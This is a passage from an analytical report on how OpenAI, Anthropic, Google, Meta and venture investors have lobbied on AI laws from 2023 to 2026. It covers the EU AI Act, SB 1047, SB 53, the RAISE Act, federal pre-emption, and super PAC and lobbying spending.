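| Federal moratorium of 2025 | State governments | No enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

Small companies are largely exempt from the American state laws. A startup with $100 million in revenue would have paid nothing under SB 1047 unless it trained a model costing more than $100 million or spent over $10 million modifying someone else's. Sacks's complaint about fixed costs fits Europe's threshold better, because that threshold does not depend on revenue.

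### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, put heavy duties on AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. European lawmakers then considered extending these duties to general-purpose models. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. TIME published the paper in June 2023, and by then the European Parliament's draft no longer treated general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

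The timing of Altman's request for licences makes it look less generous. He asked the US Senate for them on 16 May 2023, when an American licensing agency was a distant prospect. About a week later, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the European law already being negotiated. He soon said it had no plans to leave.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is consistent with wanting lighter rules rather than a barrier against competitors. It had more money and lawyers than any European startup, so costly documentation duties would have hurt those startups more, and a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have welcomed them. Late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, some of the strongest opposition came from Mistral, a young French developer of open-weight models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing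 the binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The proposal failed, but the final law exempts open models from some of the duties if they fall below the threshold for the strictest rules.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a simple way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, Google signed with stated reservations, and Meta refused. The signatures are weak evidence of commitment, because the Act binds all four companies anyway and a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to choose the easier way to comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its latest pace of sales.

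### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first American bill that would have seriously restricted the leading labs. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later such violations up to 30%. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

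OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that regulating frontier AI was a job for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google, Meta, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would have had to comply.

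In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to sue mainly when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, rather than whenever officials disliked a company's precautions, and it objected to creating a new state agency to set standards. Wiener accepted many of these changes. In August Dario Amodei told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

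Critics can fairly say that Anthropic used its reputation for caution to weaken a law that would have bound it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so detailed rules might have required useless ones. That was a reasonable argument in 2024, but the amendments also reduced Anthropic's own legal risk.

Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support, while OpenAI opposed it. Meta feared being held responsible for what others did with its open-weight models, so the bill would have burdened a major open rival of both labs. If that advantage explained Anthropic's support, OpenAI should have been drawn to the bill too. Over 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, publicly supported the bill, so people who understood OpenAI's technology did not all share its opposition.

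Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it exempted smaller models, which might be just as dangerous as the largest and most expensive ones it covered. That exemption would have protected startups from the bill's costs.

### California's SB 53

In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to disclose information. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The bill's sponsors dropped a plan for outside audits before the bill passed. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the first fine for a model trained with $1 billion of computing could have been $100 million.

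Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said the bill would stop labs from cutting back on disclosure to compete, which is the same reasoning as in the two-lab game discussed earlier. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 much more firmly than it had SB 1047, which was a much stronger bill. It already published most of what SB 53 requires, so both views predict its support.

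OpenAI neither endorsed nor openly opposed the bill, though TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. This would have avoided duplicate paperwork but also let voluntary agreements substitute for a state law.

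OpenAI was less diplomatic towards one of the bill's supporters. During its lawsuit with Musk, its lawyers subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53. They asked for his private communications about the bill, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode, which had supported his side of the case. That concern would justify questions about Encode's funding, but it would hardly justify a request for messages about a state law. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoena did not seem great.

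OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules, as its 2026 letter to Newsom after the Hugging Face attack shows.

### New York's RAISE Act and a liability bill in Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, written by Alex Bores, one of its two sponsors, was stricter than SB 53. It forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that the company had taken no position but worried that the bill was too broad and might burden smaller companies.

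Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. The version she signed in December 2025 has no ban on risky releases, and its fines are $1 million and $3 million. After she signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it and asked Congress for a national standard. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, had campaigned against the bill, and partners at Andreessen Horowitz had criticised it.

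In California and New York, both labs were friendliest to the laws that required the least of them. That is consistent with self-protection, but a lab that cares about its mission might also prefer a weak law that passes to a strict one that doesn't, particularly after SB 1047 was vetoed.

The labs disagreed more sharply over liability. In April 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for disasters their models helped cause. The limit would have applied to developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI presented the bill as a step towards consistent rules across the country. Anthropic opposed it because it thought the bill removed too much accountability. Both labs would have benefited from the protection, so Anthropic was arguing against its own financial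 interest.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to give companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government relief from state AI laws. Google also asked for federal pre-emption. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz favoured overriding the states. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt" in the New York Times and argued that Congress should first set a national transparency standard. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July.

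The 2025 moratorium is a better test of the labs' motives than SB 53 because the two views of those motives predict opposite positions on it. The moratorium would have protected every large developer from state penalties and required nothing in return. Anthropic opposed it, which did the company some political harm. OpenAI wanted relief from state law before there were binding federal rules to replace it.

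Congress has since considered pre-empting state AI laws in exchange for imposing federal duties on labs. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo two audits a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year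 preemption of state laws* (2026).

A lab acting to protect itself should favor this kind of trade, because two audits a year cost very little for a company with billions in revenue, and the freeze would stop states from passing anything stricter. A lab acting on its mission should accept the trade only if the audits prevent more harm than the blocked state laws would have.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft in September 2026. It would give AI companies a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. This would force a harder choice on both labs, because a company that wanted only relief from state laws would have to accept federal power to block its models, while one that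 wanted only strict rules would have to accept the loss of state laws. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by then.

Here is how the companies' positions on the earlier measures compare:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Venture investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Sought lighter rules, later signed the code | Signed the code | Signed the code with reservations | Refused to sign the code | Backers of European startups sought lighter rules |
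| SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed |
| SB 53 | Sought exemptions for companies with other agreements | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Lobbied against, according to TechCrunch | Andreessen Horowitz critical |
| RAISE Act | Supported the weaker final version | Supported the weaker final version | Did not endorse | Belonged to a group that campaigned against it | Andreessen Horowitz opposed |
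| Overriding state laws, 2025 | Asked for it | Opposed the moratorium | Asked for it | Favoured it | Andreessen Horowitz favoured it |

OpenAI's column looks more like Google's than Anthropic's. Although a charity appoints its directors, OpenAI has mostly lobbied on state law like an ordinary company. The directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety issues does not clearly cover lobbying, so they had little reason to act differently.

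### Who paid for the election campaigns

By 2026 the disagreement had reached congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in this election cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must name its donors.

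The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. It raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million supporting or opposing candidates, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's project tracking money from technology companies. The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its super PACs spent $23.3 million across 14 races, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

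Press reports often describe this as OpenAI against Anthropic, but companies and their executives have made quite different gifts:

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Their own | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Their own | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million |
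| Dario Amodei | His own | Public First's super PAC | $1 million |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Their own | Public First's super PAC | About $2.2 million |

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million and the Brockmans gave $25 million, which together made up 93% of what Leading the Future's committees raised. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* notes that the $50 million came from individuals at Andreessen Horowitz and may not reflect the firm's views, though the two men founded it. The filings likewise list the Brockmans, not OpenAI, as the donors of the $25 million. Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit, doesn't have to name its donors, so the public can't see everyone who paid for the network's campaigns.

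Leading the Future has claimed to have raised much more than the filings show. In April it said it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the gap may be money given to the affiliated nonprofit, and part may be money promised but not paid. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the Brockmans had promised $50 million in total, but they gave only half. Brockman told staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give the other $25 million and that the matter had been "so much of a distraction" (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026) obtained internal messages showing that employees had pressed him to stop (*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*).

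Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. The restriction matters less than it sounds, because if the group had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on education, a gift from Anthropic lets it spend that money on elections instead. Public First Action has passed money to its super PACs, which campaign for candidates directly.

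Anthropic was not the group's only large supporter. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and with the July gift, its share was at most about 40%. Most of the other donors have not been publicly named. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind employee gave the super PAC $250,000 and someone at OpenAI gave $5,000. Support for its aims therefore extends slightly beyond one company.

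Anthropic also has a conventional company PAC, which gives to candidates in both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and each can give at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Meta uses its own political committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, counted $1.9 million spent by June on state races in Texas and Illinois, and another $65 million in two dormant committees. Meta has therefore set aside more company money for politics than Anthropic has given Public First Action.

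### What the campaign money went towards

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Sledge's analysis of federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, more than on any other candidate, and Public First spent over $13 million supporting him.

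Leading the Future began targeting Bores in November 2025, a month before OpenAI welcomed the law he had sponsored. Brockman donated personally, and OpenAI did not choose the target. But a state legislator considering a strict AI bill would probably remember the $8.2 million better than OpenAI's statement of support. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear defeat for regulation.

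The general election went badly for the industry. Leading the Future spent the most, about $5 million, on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, and that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

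Both networks backed Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, with just over $1 million between them. Leading the Future's Republican arm also spent $260,000 supporting Obernolte about ten days before he published the June draft on pre-emption, which he co-wrote. Obernolte had favoured a national framework for years, so the money more likely rewarded his position than changed it.

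The $40 million Anthropic gave doesn't show whether its motive is commercial. At its third-quarter pace, the company earns that much revenue in a little over five hours. If the laws it prefers raised its sales by 0.1%, it would gain about $68 million a year in revenue, so a profit maximiser might consider the $40 million a good investment. The policies Anthropic wants the money to support are better evidence of its motive. When it announced the second gift, it asked for penalties on companies that break safety rules and a government power to slow or block dangerous models. Both would apply to Anthropic before most other developers.

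### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's Norwegian report *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Stan found in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) that Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter.

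The two labs still spend little on lobbying compared with their larger rivals. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in six months. Lobbying spending by the major AI companies also jumped that quarter, when Congress was considering stricter rules, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

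These totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Federal disclosure forms list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on, but the company doesn't have to say which side it took. Anthropic could have spent its $3.53 million seeking tougher audits, export controls that hurt Chinese competitors, or government contracts.

### Studies of industry influence

Most of the evidence on influence comes from documents and interviews rather than experiments or statistics. The best-known academic study is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They asked 17 experts on American AI policy what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were attempting it and how.

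The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. This differs from Sacks's fear of rules strict enough to keep startups out. Experts described *agenda-setting*, or influencing which problems legislators discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They described direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

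The study draws on seventeen interviews, so it can identify possible kinds of influence but can't measure how much any of them changed a law. It also predates the super PACs, SB 53 and the labs' split over pre-emption. The main concern it raises has still held up quite well. In California and New York, the strict version of each law failed or was narrowed, and the version that passed was mostly about disclosure.

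In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, examined how the European code of practice was written. They found that model developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while other participants had less access. This doesn't prove that the developers had more influence over the code, and Meta disliked the result enough to refuse to sign it. But the developers knew more than anyone else about what their models could do, and regulators had few other sources for that information.

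Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political gifts ahead of the midterms from AI companies, executives and investors. It puts OpenAI and Anthropic in the same small group of donors and argues that their money drowns out ordinary people, whichever side it supports. This objection applies even if Anthropic is sincere. Two networks with opposite views on frontier safety can still crowd out subjects that neither was set up to address, such as job losses or the effects of data centres on nearby towns. The ballot measures suggest voters cared a great deal about data centres.

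Nobody has yet shown statistically that AI companies' money changed legislators' votes. Researchers would need to compare similar legislators who did and did not receive support, and account for donors' preference for candidates who already agree with them. Better data will be available once the Congress elected in 2026 has voted on some AI bills.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's positions mostly fit a simple form of self-protection, in which a company tries to reduce its own regulatory burden. It sought lighter rules in Europe, opposed SB 1047, asked for exemptions from SB 53, and wanted relief from state laws before Congress had passed any binding rules. It showed much less interest in raising small rivals' costs. Several of the measures it resisted would have burdened it far more than a startup, so the common accusation that it wants regulation to keep out competitors poorly matches its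 record after 2023.

OpenAI's defenders can argue that a single federal standard would protect people better than a collection of state laws. That argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had asked for a strict federal law before seeking relief from state laws. They can also say that OpenAI must stay at the frontier to serve its mission, which gives even a sincere lab a reason to resist rules that slow it. But this could excuse opposition to almost any rule, so outsiders have no way to check it.

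The 2026 letter to Newsom is the clearest evidence against self-protection as a motive. OpenAI's staff have also opposed their leaders' politics, first by supporting SB 1047 and later by objecting to Brockman's donations. Employees appear to have influenced OpenAI's political conduct more than the Foundation has, at least in public.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has done more than any other large developer to support binding rules. It opposed the 2025 moratorium and the Illinois liability bill even though both offered it protections worth money, so self-protection does not explain either decision. Its opposition to pre-emption is conditional, however. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that Public First opposes pre-emption unless there is a strong federal standard, which leaves room for a deal.

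Some of its positions, such as its support for export controls, suit its business. Its early record is also weaker than its present reputation suggests, since it helped soften SB 1047 and worried that the original RAISE Act was too broad. Its demands have become stricter as its models have improved. In July 2026 it said that transparency alone, which was most of what it had supported the year before, was no longer enough.

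So far, Anthropic's position has mainly brought it political trouble and meant forgoing protection. None of the American state laws it has supported would have stopped it from releasing a model it considered ready. A federal bill with real power to block models would be a harder test, especially if the company lobbied for that power to cover its own next model and sought no amendments to exempt it.
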